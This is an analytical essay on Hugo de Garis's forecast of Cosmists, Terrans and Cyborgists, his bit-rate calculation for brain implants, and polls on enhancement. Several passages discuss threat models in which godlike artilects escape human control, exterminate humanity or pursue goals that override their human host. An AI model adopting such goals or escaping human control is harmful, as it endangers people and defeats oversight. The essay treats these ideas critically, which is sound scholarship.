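# Hugo de Garis's Cyborgists: Becoming Artilects Instead of Building or Banning Them

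## The three camps and what the Cyborgists want

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis expected humanity to divide into three political camps during the 21st century. The Cyborgists want to become machines of godlike intelligence by adding artificial components to their brains. The Cosmists want to build such machines as separate beings, and the Terrans want to ban them. De Garis expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions, and some Cyborgists hope that merging with the machines would remove its cause.

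De Garis spent much of the 1990s and 2000s evolving neural circuits in electronic hardware. A program mutated the instructions that wired a chip, tested the resulting circuits and kept the better ones. He planned to combine thousands of these circuits into "artificial brains" that would control robots, and from 2008 he directed such a project at Xiamen University in China.

### Artilects and the quarrel over building them

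"Artilect" is de Garis's short form of "artificial intellect". He was already calling for a world conference on the "artilect debate" in *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989). *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), a philosophy paper he wrote in May 1989, reserved the word for machines that can modify themselves and that humans cannot control. Twelve years later, he put more weight on capacity. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book draft, describes an artilect as a "godlike massively intelligent machine" with trillions of trillions of times the mental capacity of a human, a figure he took from estimates of raw processing rates. ETC Books published the finished book in 2005, so the draft is good evidence of what de Garis thought in 2001 but weaker evidence of the book's final wording.

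Cosmists see the artilect as the next step in evolution and humanity as the stepping stone to it. Human beings live some eighty years in a universe billions of years old, and Cosmists want something to exist that can travel through that universe and understand it. De Garis described this view as a religion that a scientist could believe in. In the 2001 draft, he illustrated it with a visitor of godlike powers who comes to Earth three billion years ago and alters the DNA of every bacterium so that no many-celled creature can ever evolve, which means no plants, no animals and no Beethoven. Many-celled life was bad for the bacteria it ate, but he thought its absence would have been a tragedy. Cosmists think the same of a ban on artilects. By de Garis's definition, they accept the risk that artilects will exterminate humanity. The analogy holds only if artilects would create something worth that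 loss, and he admitted that humans would be too limited to recognise it.

Terrans answer that nobody should take such a risk. An artilect might regard people much as people regard mosquitoes, and de Garis thought no engineer could rule this out in advance, because artilects would be too complex to design and would have to be evolved. He knew from his own circuits that an engineer can evolve something that works without understanding how it works. Factory tests would not help either, since a machine at least as intelligent as a human could be dangerous during the test. Only a complete ban eliminates the risk, and to enforce one the Terrans would be ready to kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of other people. In the draft, de Garis also had the Terrans argue that people fear what is alien to them, and that this fear spoils their lives whether or not it is well founded. They argue too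 that the Cosmists would be risking the lives of people who never agreed to it, even if they moved to a colony in deep space, because the artilects could come back.

De Garis calls the war between these two groups of humans the "artilect war". He distinguished it from a war between humans and artilects, which he thought humans could not win. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008), a conference paper that shares its title with the book, describes how the war between the two groups would start. In this scenario, household robots grow cleverer every year, political parties form around the question, and opponents murder company heads and sabotage robot factories. The Terrans then strike first, while they still can, but the Cosmists are prepared. De Garis estimated billions of deaths by extending a graph of deaths in major wars to the late 21st century. The graph 's figures are 1 million for the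 Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. Three wars are too few to support a curve reliably, and the curve could at most indicate how large such a war would be, not how likely it is. In the draft's glossary, de Garis conceded that the camps would hardly have time to go to war if fewer than about five years passed between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and its explosive growth.

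### How the third camp entered

For more than a decade, de Garis published forecasts with only two camps. In his 1989 paper, he set the Cosmists against the "Terras", as he then called them, and suggested as a way out that Cosmist scientists might move to a remote planet, build their artilects there and suffer the consequences. Nobody in that paper adds anything to a human brain. Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a mailing-list post about an interview de Garis gave to *Wired*, reported the same two camps, as did de Garis (2001) in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, an essay of 26 February 2001.

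The third camp appears in the book draft. De Garis signed the February essay from a laboratory in Brussels and the draft from Utah State University, his next post, so the draft is probably the later of the two. He attributed the idea to unnamed social movements of the late 1990s, which had advocated moving in three phases from human to cyborg (a cybernetic organism, part human and part machine) to artilect. In the chapter on the Terrans, he wrote that "one could argue" for a third category, the "Cyborgs", and in the glossary he left open whether they were a third category or a subgroup of the Cosmists.

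Quite a few readers had emailed de Garis to complain that he underrated the cyborgs, and he printed some of the letters with replies. One correspondent thought it obvious that people would want to expand themselves mentally and physically once they could, and expected the natural human form to disappear gradually. De Garis replied that he had considered three groups when he first thought about the politics of artilects, but decided against it because he wanted a simple scenario and could include the Cyborgs among the Cosmists. He also believed that an advanced cyborg would differ so little from an artilect built from scratch that Terrans would hate both alike. If his recollection is right, the earlier texts leave the cyborgs out by choice. He did concede that for a while, when artilects were still small, the human and artificial parts of a cyborg might contribute comparably to its performance,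 and that the distinction would be useful during that period.

De Garis gave the Cyborgs a larger role in his 2008 conference paper. He still wrote of two groups, "possibly three", but he gave the Cyborgs their own section of arguments, alongside those of the other two, and called their doctrine "Cyborgism". He expected each camp to have its own political party. The war in the paper is still between Cosmists and Terrans, although the Terrans plan to kill the Cyborgs in the same purge as the Cosmists.

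Until then, de Garis had used "Cyborg" both for a person with an artificial brain component and for a person who merely wanted one. He used a separate name for the advocate, "Cyborgist", in his article *The Coming Artilect War*, where a line under the title asks whether readers are cosmists, Terrans or cyborgists. He wrote the article while directing the Artificial Brain Lab at Xiamen and retired late in 2010, so the name was in use by then at the latest. The subtitle of the 2005 book includes only "Cosmists vs. Terrans". In the article, unlike in the conference paper, de Garis predicted a war "between the Terrans, Cosmists and Cyborgists", with the third camp as a party to it.

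De Garis has nevertheless kept the original opposition between Cosmists and Terrans as his main frame. He returned to it in an interview with the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, which the Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?* summarised in 2026. Cyborgs were one of many topics in the interview, between simulation theory and cryonics.

### Two motives, and a third attraction

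The Cyborgists mainly want an experience. In the 2001 draft, de Garis wrote that they want to know what it is like to be an artilect, and that they want to be superhuman. In 2008 he contrasted them with people who would only watch as the machines became more intelligent, writing that Cyborgists want to "become gods".

The Cyborgists are close to the Cosmists because both groups want artilects to exist, but Cyborgists want to become artilects themselves rather than build them and stay human. De Garis therefore thought the two groups were obvious allies, as long as the cyborgs had not yet advanced far beyond ordinary humans. The cyborgs might need the alliance, since hardly anyone else would accept them. He also thought that many Cosmists might become frightened and join the Terrans once they saw how real cyborgs behaved.

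The second motive is peace, which de Garis attributed only to "some Cyborgs" in the conference paper. They reason that Terrans and Cosmists quarrel because one kind of being may come to dominate or exterminate another. If humans instead became artilects gradually, a superior species would never confront an inferior one, and eventually no unaltered humans would be left to object to the artilects or be threatened by them. De Garis called this hope naive because it would work only if everyone changed at the same rate.

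One person can satisfy the first motive with a single implant, but the second requires the whole species, and someone who mainly wants to be superhuman has no reason to wait for everyone else. When de Garis later defined the Cyborgists in *The Coming Artilect War*, he combined the two motives, writing that Cyborgists would become artilect gods, "thus avoiding the bitter conflict" between the other camps. In the next paragraph, he still forecast the war.

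A reader's letter added a third attraction by proposing to transfer human memories and thoughts into an intelligent machine, so that people would feel they were still alive inside it. De Garis answered that science might be able to scan a brain and load its contents into a computer within about twenty years, though a scan good enough to capture everything a person can do might take fifty years or more. He was willing to call such a computer a cyborg "in a functional sense", and he expected many people to choose the procedure for immortality alone. Terrans might even find these machines less alien than pure artilects, as long as the human part dominated. He assumed without argument that the scanned person would live on in the machine, although the whole appeal of the procedure depends on it.

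### From human to cyborg to artilect

De Garis pointed out in the draft that the word "cyborg" is broad enough to include a soldier with a wooden leg or a patient with a pacemaker. His Cyborgists are interested in adding components to the brain, which could increase its memory or speed.

He also thought that the usual definition of a cyborg, "part human, part machine", would become outdated. Electronic parts were shrinking towards the size of molecules, and living cells are collections of molecular machines, so at that scale an implant and the tissue around it might consist of the same carbon chemistry. He proposed to read the definition as "part natural, part artificial", where the natural part is purely a product of evolution and the artificial part is made by engineers. This matters for the procedure he had in mind because the revised definition includes a component that grows inside the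 head, so a surgeon would not have to implant a device.

De Garis described several ways a person might become an artilect. One was to keep adding components, perhaps using genetic engineering to enlarge the skull to make room for them. But he thought a few cubic centimetres of molecular-scale circuitry would be enough, with almost no enlargement of the skull. In the smallest version, a simple injection puts about a cubic millimetre of material into the brain, where it assembles itself and grows connections to the surrounding cells. He supposed that experimenters would begin with mice. The person would look the same as before, so Cyborgists could hope that people who would never agree to a visible change would accept this one.

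The injection depends on technologies that did not exist when de Garis wrote: memory that stores one bit on a single atom, circuits that compute without giving off heat, and machines that build themselves molecule by molecule. He expected the first by about 2020 and a well-developed nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, between 2020 and 2030. The draft contains no design for the material, so the procedure is best read as a list of what an implant would have to do. De Garis writes least about the hardest step, in which the implant grows "appropriate connections" to the brain. In the same draft, he wrote that science knew very little about how the brain works, what memory is or what a thought is. He trusted that molecular tools would fill the gap.

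An injection would mainly be the start of the third phase. De Garis expected an artilect inside a human head to grow frustrated with the limits of the human body and leave it for a carrier that had more senses, could live forever, and could travel away from the planet. A Cyborgist who completed the process would give up the human body as well as the human brain.

### De Garis's own allegiance

De Garis did not count himself among the Cyborgists in any of these texts. Asked in the February 2001 essay whether he was a Cosmist or a Terran, he answered "I'm both". In the draft he was more exact, saying "publicly I'm Terran" and "Privately I'm Cosmist". His public Terran position was limited to warning people early enough that they could stop the Cosmists if they chose. He thought it premature to halt research on artificial brains and continued his own. In *The Coming Artilect War* he was still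 a Cosmist in private, but in public he now admitted only to "mixed feelings". As of 2026, the Lifeboat Foundation describes him as torn.

De Garis wanted artilects to exist, whoever or whatever they turned out to be. He also expected to die in the 2030s, decades before anyone could become one by injection, which may be why the prospect never seems to have tempted him personally.

*Hugo de Garis*, Ford's undated introduction to a video interview, fits less easily with this. Ford asks how people might avoid uselessness as AI takes over economically valuable work, and gives de Garis's answer as "Merge with the machines". The words are Ford's paraphrase, and advice about staying useful is quite different from a wish to become a god. The advice is still compatible with the older texts. In 2001 de Garis had called it naive to believe that merging would prevent the war, but he never denied that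 people could merge, and he expected millions to try.

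## De Garis's calculation: how much of a cyborg would still be human

De Garis argued that even a tiny implant would leave almost nothing human in a cyborg's thinking. He based this on a calculation comparing how many bits (0s and 1s) the brain and the implant could process per second.

### The brain against a few cubic centimetres

In the 2001 draft, de Garis assumed that the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that each handles 10 bits a second on average, so the whole brain handles 10¹⁶ bits a second. He assumed that the implant takes up a few cubic centimetres and contains nearly 10²⁴ atoms, each storing one bit that it can switch in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). The implant would therefore handle 10²⁴ × 10¹⁵ = 10³⁹ bits a second.

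Dividing 10³⁹ by 10¹⁶ gives 10²³, so the human part of this cyborg would supply about one part in 10²³ of the processing. De Garis wrote "about a trillionth of a trillionth", which is a tenth of what his figures imply, but the error hardly matters here.

The ratio comes mostly from speed. Each atom in the implant switches a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) times as fast as a synapse, while the implant has a billion (10⁹) times as many atoms as the brain has synapses.

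The number of atoms is realistic. Twelve grams of diamond fill about 3.4 cubic centimetres and contain 6 × 10²³ atoms. But de Garis assigned a bit to every atom, which leaves none for wires or for a mechanism to read the bits. His figure for the brain is rough too. He gave 10 bits a second as a synapse's maximum rate in the 2008 conference paper, but as its average rate in the draft. Even if an implant needed a thousand atoms for each bit, it would exceed the brain by a factor of 10²⁰.

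### A grain of sand in a baby's brain

The injected implant would take up only about a cubic millimetre. In quartz sand, that volume contains some 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms. At 10¹⁵ switches a second each, they would process 8 × 10³⁴ bits a second, or 8 × 10¹⁸ times as many as the brain. De Garis's published ratios vary considerably:

| Text | Object | Ratio to the brain, as stated | Ratio recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
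| de Garis, 2001 draft | A few cubic centimetres | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| de Garis, 2001 draft | A cubic millimetre | 10²¹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| de Garis, 2008 paper | A handheld object | 10²⁴ | 10²³ |
| Vice interview | A grain of sand | "a billion or something" | 8 × 10¹⁵ |

The last row assumes a grain of one cubic millimetre and the slower switching rate that de Garis gave Vice, a trillion times a second. He was speaking off the cuff, which probably explains the low figure. In the 2008 paper he multiplied 10²⁴ by 10¹⁵ and rounded the answer up to 10⁴⁰. He kept to the largest figures afterwards. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his recent interview, he still expects minds trillions of trillions of times more capable than human ones. Even a factor of a billion would make the human share negligible, so his conclusion holds whichever ratio is right, provided that the implant could run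 at such speeds and that processing rate is the right thing to measure.

In *The Coming Artilect War*, de Garis illustrated the point with a young mother who chooses to add "a grain of artilectual sand" to her newborn baby's brain. The grain has so much computing capacity that she has in effect "killed" the baby (the quotation marks are de Garis's) and left an artilect in human disguise. He also imagined older parents who watch their grown children become cyborgs and feel that they have lost them.

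De Garis applied the phrase about the disguise to an adult cyborg in the 2001 draft, before he applied it to the baby. In the draft, he attributed the judgement to the Terrans, who would see such a person as a human body carrying an artilect's brain around. In the later article, he made the judgement in his own voice. The baby suits his argument better than an adult would, because a newborn has hardly any memories or settled character. Its mind would develop with the grain and might consist mostly of it. An adult who receives the same grain already has plans and attachments, and de Garis did not explain why those would vanish.

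He later used the calculation to criticise transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. De Garis (2012) complained in *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* that they think about better memory, faster thought and longer, healthier lives, while the same technology would dwarf human capacities. He wrote that a cubic millimetre of sand has a quintillion (10¹⁸) times the computing capacity of a brain, which fits the recalculation above. He called the transhumanists "childishly optimistic" for ignoring whether humanity should build artilects at all.

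The complaint applies to people who expect to stay recognisably human with a few improvements. It has less force against Cyborgists, who would hardly object to the size of the change. It also depends on an implant having the greatest capacity that a piece of matter could have, but an engineer could build a much weaker device, and a patient could ask for one.

### Heat, and the forecast for 2020

De Garis knew that ordinary electronics could not work at this density. In the 1960s, the physicist Rolf Landauer found that a computer must give off heat whenever it erases information. The minimum for one bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

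That is a tiny amount, but the implant switches 10³⁹ times a second. If every switch erased one bit, the implant would give off at least 3 × 10¹⁸ watts, around 17 times the power of the sunlight reaching the Earth. The cubic millimetre of sand would give off about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ watts, more than ten times what humanity uses. De Garis wrote that such circuits would explode, not just melt.

His answer was reversible computing, which avoids erasing information. He explained it with two kinds of gate, the basic circuits that make up computers. An AND gate takes in two bits and puts out one, so some information is lost and it isn't always possible to work out the inputs from the output. A Fredkin gate has three inputs and three outputs and loses no information. A computer made of Fredkin gates could calculate a result, copy it, and then run backwards to its starting state. The copying might produce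 a little heat, and the process would take about twice as long.

The theory is sound, but it describes an ideal. Practical designs for reversible circuits save energy by switching slowly, but de Garis needed each atom to switch in a femtosecond. In his example of a one-atom memory, an atom with an excited electron stands for 1 and an unexcited atom for 0. Exciting an electron typically takes at least one electronvolt (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). At 10³⁹ switches a second, about 1.6 × 10²⁰ joules would move in and out of the atoms every second. The brain gives off about 20 watts. To add no more than that, the implant would have to recover all but about one part in 10¹⁹ of the energy at each switch. De Garis offered no design for this, and no known device comes close.

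Without reversible computing, heat limits how fast an implant can process bits. An implant that may give off one watt, and that erases bits at Landauer's minimum, could process about 3 × 10²⁰ bits a second. This is 30,000 times de Garis's estimate of the brain's rate, so the human part would still be small. Present chips use far more energy than the minimum. At ten thousand times the minimum, the same implant would process 3 × 10¹⁶ bits a second, and the brain would supply a quarter of the total. If implants are subject to this heat limit, the period in which brain and implant contribute similar amounts of processing could last much longer than de Garis supposed.

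His forecast of one bit per atom by about 2020 also failed for commercial products. De Garis derived the date by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every year or two. IBM researchers did store a bit on a single holmium atom in 2017, but they worked a few degrees above absolute zero and needed a specialised microscope to read it. Flash memory chips of the mid-2020s hold some 15 to 30 billion bits per square millimetre, in a stack of layers around a hundredth of a millimetre thick. Each bit therefore takes up tens of millions of atoms. The missed date weakens the method of extending a trend all the way down to the atom, though it does not prove that denser memory is impossible.

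### Why processing rate is a poor measure of a mind

Even if engineers solve the heat problem, de Garis's comparison equates ten atoms with a human brain. Ten atoms that each switch 10¹⁵ times a second process 10¹⁶ bits a second, which is his figure for the brain. But at one bit per atom, they can store only ten bits, and nobody would say that they equal a brain. Since a system with no intelligence can have an enormous switching rate, a ratio of switching rates cannot be a ratio of intelligence.

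Comparing memory alone gives smaller ratios, because it leaves out the hundred-trillion-fold advantage in speed. If each synapse stores about one bit, the implant of a few cubic centimetres holds a billion times as much as the brain, and the cubic millimetre of sand holds 80,000 times as much.

De Garis accepted part of this objection. In *The Coming Artilect War*, he agreed that a machine would need circuitry like the brain's as well as a massive processing rate, and he expected neuroscience to supply that circuitry. Researchers under Henry Markram in Switzerland had modelled a small column of a rat's cortex on a supercomputer, and de Garis predicted a simulation of the whole rat brain within a decade and of the human brain a decade or two later. In the 2008 paper, he also gave a counterexample to his own measure, noting that the best supercomputers were then close to the brain's estimated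 rate yet "far from being intelligent by human standards".

De Garis fell back on an argument from existence. In the 2001 draft, he pointed out that a fertilised egg grows into an intelligent, conscious being, so molecules can arrange themselves in the right way, and science could eventually copy the process. This is a good reason to think that artificial intelligence is possible. It gives much less support to the figure of 10²³, because the one working example runs at 10¹⁶ bits a second. Nobody can infer from a human brain how much better a mind with 10²³ times the capacity would be, or whether anyone could organise so much capacity into a single mind. Light needs about 33,000 femtoseconds to travel one centimetre, so a signal between distant parts of the implant would take as long as tens of thousands of switching operations.

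### Who would be in control

The human part of a cyborg can do a small share of the processing and still have a large share of the control. A phone chip with 15 billion transistors and three billion cycles a second performs more than 10¹⁶ switches a second, even if only one transistor in a thousand switches in each cycle. By de Garis's measure, the phone already outperforms its owner's brain. But the owner still decides what to do with it, because the phone mostly carries out tasks that people set.

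The cerebellum is a similar example. It sits at the back of the head and contains roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons. People born without one usually have trouble with movement and speech, and often some difficulty with thinking, but they are still persons with their own characters. What a part of the brain does and which other parts it can influence matter more than how many cells it has.

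An implant could likewise act as a store of memories or a calculator that the rest of the brain consults. A device with no aims apart from its owner's would have no reason to become frustrated with a human body. De Garis expected the artilect to become frustrated, but his artilect had goals of its own, and the takeover follows from those goals rather than from the calculation.

He also remarked that such a cyborg might spend a trillionth of a trillionth of its processing time acting like a human, and asked what the point would be. The same figure can support the opposite conclusion. If ordinary human thought and feeling take so little processing time, a cyborg could keep all of them and hardly notice. Whether it would want to keep them depends on its motives, which can't be inferred from its processing speed.

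De Garis has a better argument based on speed. He estimated that electronic signals travel about a million times faster than signals between neurons, and that an artilect of human intelligence could do the work of a four-year doctorate in about 30 seconds. While a person hesitated for one second, an implant that fast could do what would take a human brain eleven and a half days. The brain could still set general goals, but it could not check individual decisions before the implant had made them. This problem arises with a millionfold advantage, so most of the corrections to the larger figures don't remove it. It would not arise if the implant waited for instructions.

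### Whether the person would survive

De Garis's word "killed" raises the question of whether someone who receives an implant is still the same person afterwards, which his calculation does not address. The philosopher Susan Schneider discusses this question in *Artificial You* (2019). Many advocates of merging believe that a person is essentially a pattern of information processing, which could continue in different material. Schneider points out that an enhancement changes the pattern, so anyone who holds this view must explain which changes a person survives and which produce somebody else. She doubts that there is a principled place to draw the line. Spreading the changes over many years does not settle the matter, since small alterations add up, and a Cyborgist who hopes to become a god might die in the process and be replaced by a different being.

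She also asks whether artificial components could be conscious. Some philosophers think consciousness depends on biology, while functionalists think it depends on how a system is organised, whatever it is made of. If it depends on biology, a person who replaced the parts of the brain that produce experience would gradually lose consciousness, perhaps while still behaving normally. An implant that added to those parts without replacing them would avoid this danger, but most of the cyborg's processing would then be unconscious.

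Defenders of gradual replacement reply with a well-known thought experiment in which surgeons replace one neuron with an artificial part that responds to every signal just as the neuron did. The person would think, remember and act as before, and it is hard to believe that losing one neuron would kill them. The surgeons then repeat the operation until no natural neurons remain. The person doesn't seem to disappear at any step, so they seem to survive the whole series.

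The reply is persuasive for functionalists, but it covers only parts that do the same job as the neurons they replace, and cyborgists want parts that do more. The forum post *how humans will achieve immortality by transcending biology* proposes that humans become AI by way of a cyborg stage, starting with an implant that improves memory, executive function and IQ. Engineers who receive these implants would design better ones, and the improvements would compound. Every step in that process alters how the person thinks, so the neuron-by-neuron argument does not apply to it.

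Growing up is a closer comparison. An adult thinks in ways a small child cannot, and has different beliefs and desires, yet most people accept that the child survived. Each stage developed out of the one before and kept some of its memories and attachments. If survival requires only this kind of continuity, a person could in principle survive very large enhancements if they came slowly enough. Someone who doubled their processing rate every year would take about 63 years to reach the capacity of de Garis's cubic millimetre of sand. The brain's share at the end would be the same one part in 8 × 10¹⁸ as after a sudden injection, but someone who had lived through those years would have a much stronger claim to be the same person as at the start.

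## Would merging prevent the war? The political argument and the polls

Even if a cyborg remains the same person, the hope for peace depends on whether everyone else merges too. If all humans became artilects step by step, there would be no unaltered humans left for artilects to dominate, and the Terrans would have nothing to fight over.

De Garis objected that people would not all change at the same rate. In the 2001 draft, he expected millions or even billions to refuse any large change to their brains. Later in the draft, he was less certain. The fourth of his eight ways humanity might avoid catastrophe is that becoming a cyborg proves so attractive that no Terrans remain. He called this "harder to judge" and thought that people might follow friends who had benefited from an implant. But some would still find the idea repellent, and rich countries could afford implants sooner than poor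 ones. Even if nobody objected, people in poorer countries who wanted implants could still fall behind.

### What the same-rate condition requires

Enhancing everyone at literally the same rate would keep them equal only if they also started at the same time. Suppose that everyone with an implant doubles their mental capacity each year, but one group starts ten years after another. The early group stays about a thousand times ahead for as long as the doubling lasts. If both groups start together but one doubles only every two years, the gap reaches about a thousand times after 20 years and a million times after 40.

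Merging might only postpone the war, because De Garis also described how conflict could return after everyone had become an artilect. His artilects compute with atoms and molecules, but he speculated that they might learn to compute with quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. Beings that computed with quarks would outclass the artilects by a factor of 10²⁴, and the artilects would have to decide whether to risk building them. He called the resulting conflict a "scaling war". Nobody knows how to build a computer out of quarks, but any great improvement that some artilects wanted and others feared could cause the same conflict.

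In another respect, the condition is stronger than the argument needs. Peace requires that people without implants feel safer than they would in a war, and they might feel safe without being equal. A legal limit on implants could make them feel safe. In the first example above, the late group would catch up ten years after the early group reached the limit, and people who refused implants would be behind by a known amount. But the limit would have to be low enough for ordinary humans to enforce, and Cyborgists who want to become gods would have to give up their main aim.

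### Why Terrans might attack cyborgs

*Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012) introduces an interview with de Garis by summarising his forecast that a sizeable part of humanity will not accept being "cyborged" and will not permit the risk of extinction at the hands of advanced cyborgs and artilects. These are separate claims, since someone can refuse cosmetic surgery without wanting to ban it. De Garis therefore needs a reason why Terrans would stop other people from having implants.

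His reason is that an advanced cyborg would be just as dangerous as any other artilect. That is plausible for an implant with the capacities he calculated, but it does not apply to a modest memory aid. Terrans could permit modest implants and ban powerful ones, and de Garis expected people to draw a similar line for genetic engineering. He thought parents would remove disease genes from their future children, and some would make them a little taller or cleverer. People would argue about borderline changes, but most parents would keep their children close to the existing human range for fear of producing a "monster". Brain implants could follow the same course if they improved gradually. De Garis thought they would not, because a cubic millimetre of his material would already make someone an artilect.

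An invisible implant might be easier for Terrans to accept, but de Garis also expected them to grow more paranoid if they could not tell cyborgs from humans at a distance. The same person may trust an implant in their own head and fear one in a neighbour's. In the draft, Terrans scan the brains of people leaving the Earth to look for cyborgs, and might kill those they find. Fear of hidden enemies could lead to persecution, and de Garis predicted an "artilect-witch-hunt" against Cosmists. But a first strike would be harder if the Terrans did not know whom to attack.

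In the 2008 paper, de Garis argued that the spread of cyborgs would "hasten the alarm of the Terrans" and bring their first strike closer. Every new cyborg would be a sign to the Terrans that they were losing their chance to win.

Political scientists call this a preventive war. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a shift in power can cause a war even when both sides would prefer a settlement, because the rising side cannot commit to not exploiting its future strength. Cyborgs would have an extreme form of this problem, because a cyborg might sincerely promise to leave the Terrans alone but could not guarantee that it would still want to keep that promise after another upgrade.

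This is a good reason to expect danger, but it does not make war inevitable. The Terrans expect a first strike to kill millions of people, while de Garis predicts that the war itself will kill billions. If the war killed half of humanity, striking first would save lives among people then alive only if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 50 percentage points. Terrans who cared about future generations might accept a smaller reduction, and others might start a war because they expected it to be short. Governments have also passed up chances to strike first. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s and decided against it, although American officials expected China to become much more dangerous once it had the bomb.

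Terran hostility would give the cyborgs a reason to join the Cosmists, and the alliance would confirm what the Terrans already believed. In de Garis's scenario, the Cosmists build a secret colony on an asteroid, disguised as a mining business or a religious order, and early cyborgs help them plan it.

But the allies would not want quite the same thing. In the 2008 paper, de Garis estimated that an artilect the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵² bits a second, about a trillion times as many as a handheld one. A cyborg whose implant fitted inside a human skull would be weaker than the largest machines the Cosmists hoped to build by at least that factor. Such a cyborg would have much the same reason as a Terran to fear those machines, so some cyborgs might support a ban on separate artilects.

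### Regulation, separation and slow acceptance

De Garis expected regulation to come before the war. In the 2001 draft, a series of accidents turns the public against intelligent machines, and the United Nations tries to limit their intelligence. Countries that depend on the industry resist at first, but eventually every government adopts Terran policies. He called this the "most probable scenario". The war follows because the Cosmists continue in secret.

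33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) disputes de Garis's claim that Terran politicians would stop artilects by outlawing them. The article compares this to saying that nobody will ever clone a human because cloning will be illegal. It argues that someone with the ability and the will would do it somewhere. Yet nobody is known to have cloned a person in the decades since Dolly the sheep was born in 1996.

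Gene editing is a better example of a rule that failed. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities could punish him because breaking the rules had not made him more powerful. Regulation of implants could survive violations like his, but perhaps not one that produced an artilect.

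Separation might also reduce the danger. Finney reported the roboticist Hans Moravec's suggestion that if AIs moved into space, they might leave the Earth alone for some time, bringing temporary stability. De Garis considered a similar outcome, in which Cosmists escape into deep space and build artilects that then leave the solar system. He wrote that it "might just be the one that happens in reality", but thought it unlikely because the Terrans had far more people to work on weapons and would eventually catch the fleeing Cosmists. He compared his asteroid scenario, in which each side threatens to destroy the other, to the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. The comparison hardly supports his forecast, since those two countries never fought a nuclear war. But cyborgs would be harder to separate from Terrans than a colony of Cosmists would be, because many cyborgs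 would be the Terrans' own children and neighbours.

In *Transhumanism*, Notaro (2014) expected enhancement to become normal. He pointed out that people already change their brain chemistry with antidepressants and caffeine, and thought most might come to accept a wireless link between the brain and a computer. He considered a posthuman future inevitable but a war over it avoidable, and he urged both sides not to start one. He also worried that religious extremists might take de Garis's forecast seriously and rebel against new technology, so the forecast would help cause the conflict it describes.

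Some evidence suggests that people may slowly come to accept merging with machines. Roger Clarke, who writes about the social effects of information technology, observes that hospital patients increasingly expect to be connected to machines and find them comforting. He thinks society has accepted the early combinations of humans and machines without much trouble. In vitro fertilisation met strong opposition before the first birth in 1978, and millions of families have used it since. But these technologies treat illness or infertility and do not give their users the power to dominate everyone else.

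In *Cyborgs-R-Us*, Levy argues that humans are already cyborgs in a clear sense, because their cognitive abilities depend on the world they have altered as well as on their brains. He considers both the fear and the excitement about merging with technology exaggerated, because merging would extend this way of life. If he is right, the Cyborgists are wrong to expect a radically new existence. His argument works better for a memory implant than for de Garis's grain of sand, and even if it shows that the fear is unjustified, it might not stop people from feeling it.

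Other critics object to the style of the forecast. An older version of Wikipedia's article on de Garis quotes the AI researcher Chris Malcolm, who dismissed his predictions as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". In a reply to de Garis's 2012 essay, Steve Richfield called belief in the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control, a religion whose followers want to create their own God.

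The religion scholar Robert Geraci developed a more careful version of this criticism in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He places de Garis among writers on robotics and AI whose forecasts resemble Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a perfect world replaces a troubled one and people receive new bodies to live in it. The Cyborgist who leaves a human body for an immortal one fits this pattern closely, and de Garis called Cosmism a religion. The resemblance doesn't make his prediction false, but it is a reason to suspect the division into two hostile camps, which suits an apocalypse better than ordinary politics, where people bargain and change sides.

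### Lecture votes and representative surveys

De Garis based his belief in a deep division partly on votes at his lectures. He asked his audiences to vote yes or no on whether humanity should build artilects even though they might wipe it out. Usually between 40% and 60% voted in favour. He had first expected about 10% Cosmists and 90% Terrans. In the 2008 paper, he concluded that the nearly even split he found would make the war more bitter.

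These votes are weak evidence. De Garis gave no audience sizes, and his listeners had chosen to attend a talk on artilects and had just heard it. In 2012, de Garis acknowledged that his polls needed "to be scaled up", but in the same sentence he used them to predict that people who rejected artilects would go to war. He had not asked his listeners whether anyone would fight. He also noticed that most people were ambivalent, as he was, and many of them might welcome a compromise.

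The votes don't measure support for merging, because the question was about separate machines. Someone who wanted an implant could vote either way. The Pew Research Center asked about implants directly in *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), a representative survey of 10,260 American adults conducted in November 2021. It described computer chips in the brain that would let people process information far more quickly and accurately. 13% thought widespread use of the chips would be a good idea for society, 56% thought it would be a bad idea, and 31% were unsure. 20% would want such an implant themselves, and 78% would not.

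In an earlier Pew survey of 4,726 American adults, published in 2016, 32% wanted an implant that would improve their concentration and information processing, and 66% did not. Interest may have fallen between the surveys, but the question wording also changed.

These figures support de Garis's claim that people would not all change together. If everyone acted on their answer, around 50 million American adults would choose an implant and some 200 million would refuse. Many people might change their minds once they saw a device working. The 2022 figures also cover only the United States and predate both ChatGPT and the first human trial of an implant by Elon Musk's company Neuralink.

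The survey gives less support to his prediction that people will viscerally reject cyborgs. Pew found that 77% of Americans favoured brain implants to help paralysed people move, and 64% favoured them to treat mental decline in old age. About half said enhancement implants would be more acceptable if they did not require surgery, and de Garis's injection would not require it. Most Americans seem to object to particular uses of an implant, which a government could regulate separately. Pew did not ask whether people would support violence against those with implants, the opinion that matters most for de Garis's forecast.

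### The order of events

De Garis still expects a conflict over artilects. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his June 2026 interview, he treats current AI systems almost as intellectual companions but doubts that humanity can guarantee long-term control of machines that keep improving themselves.

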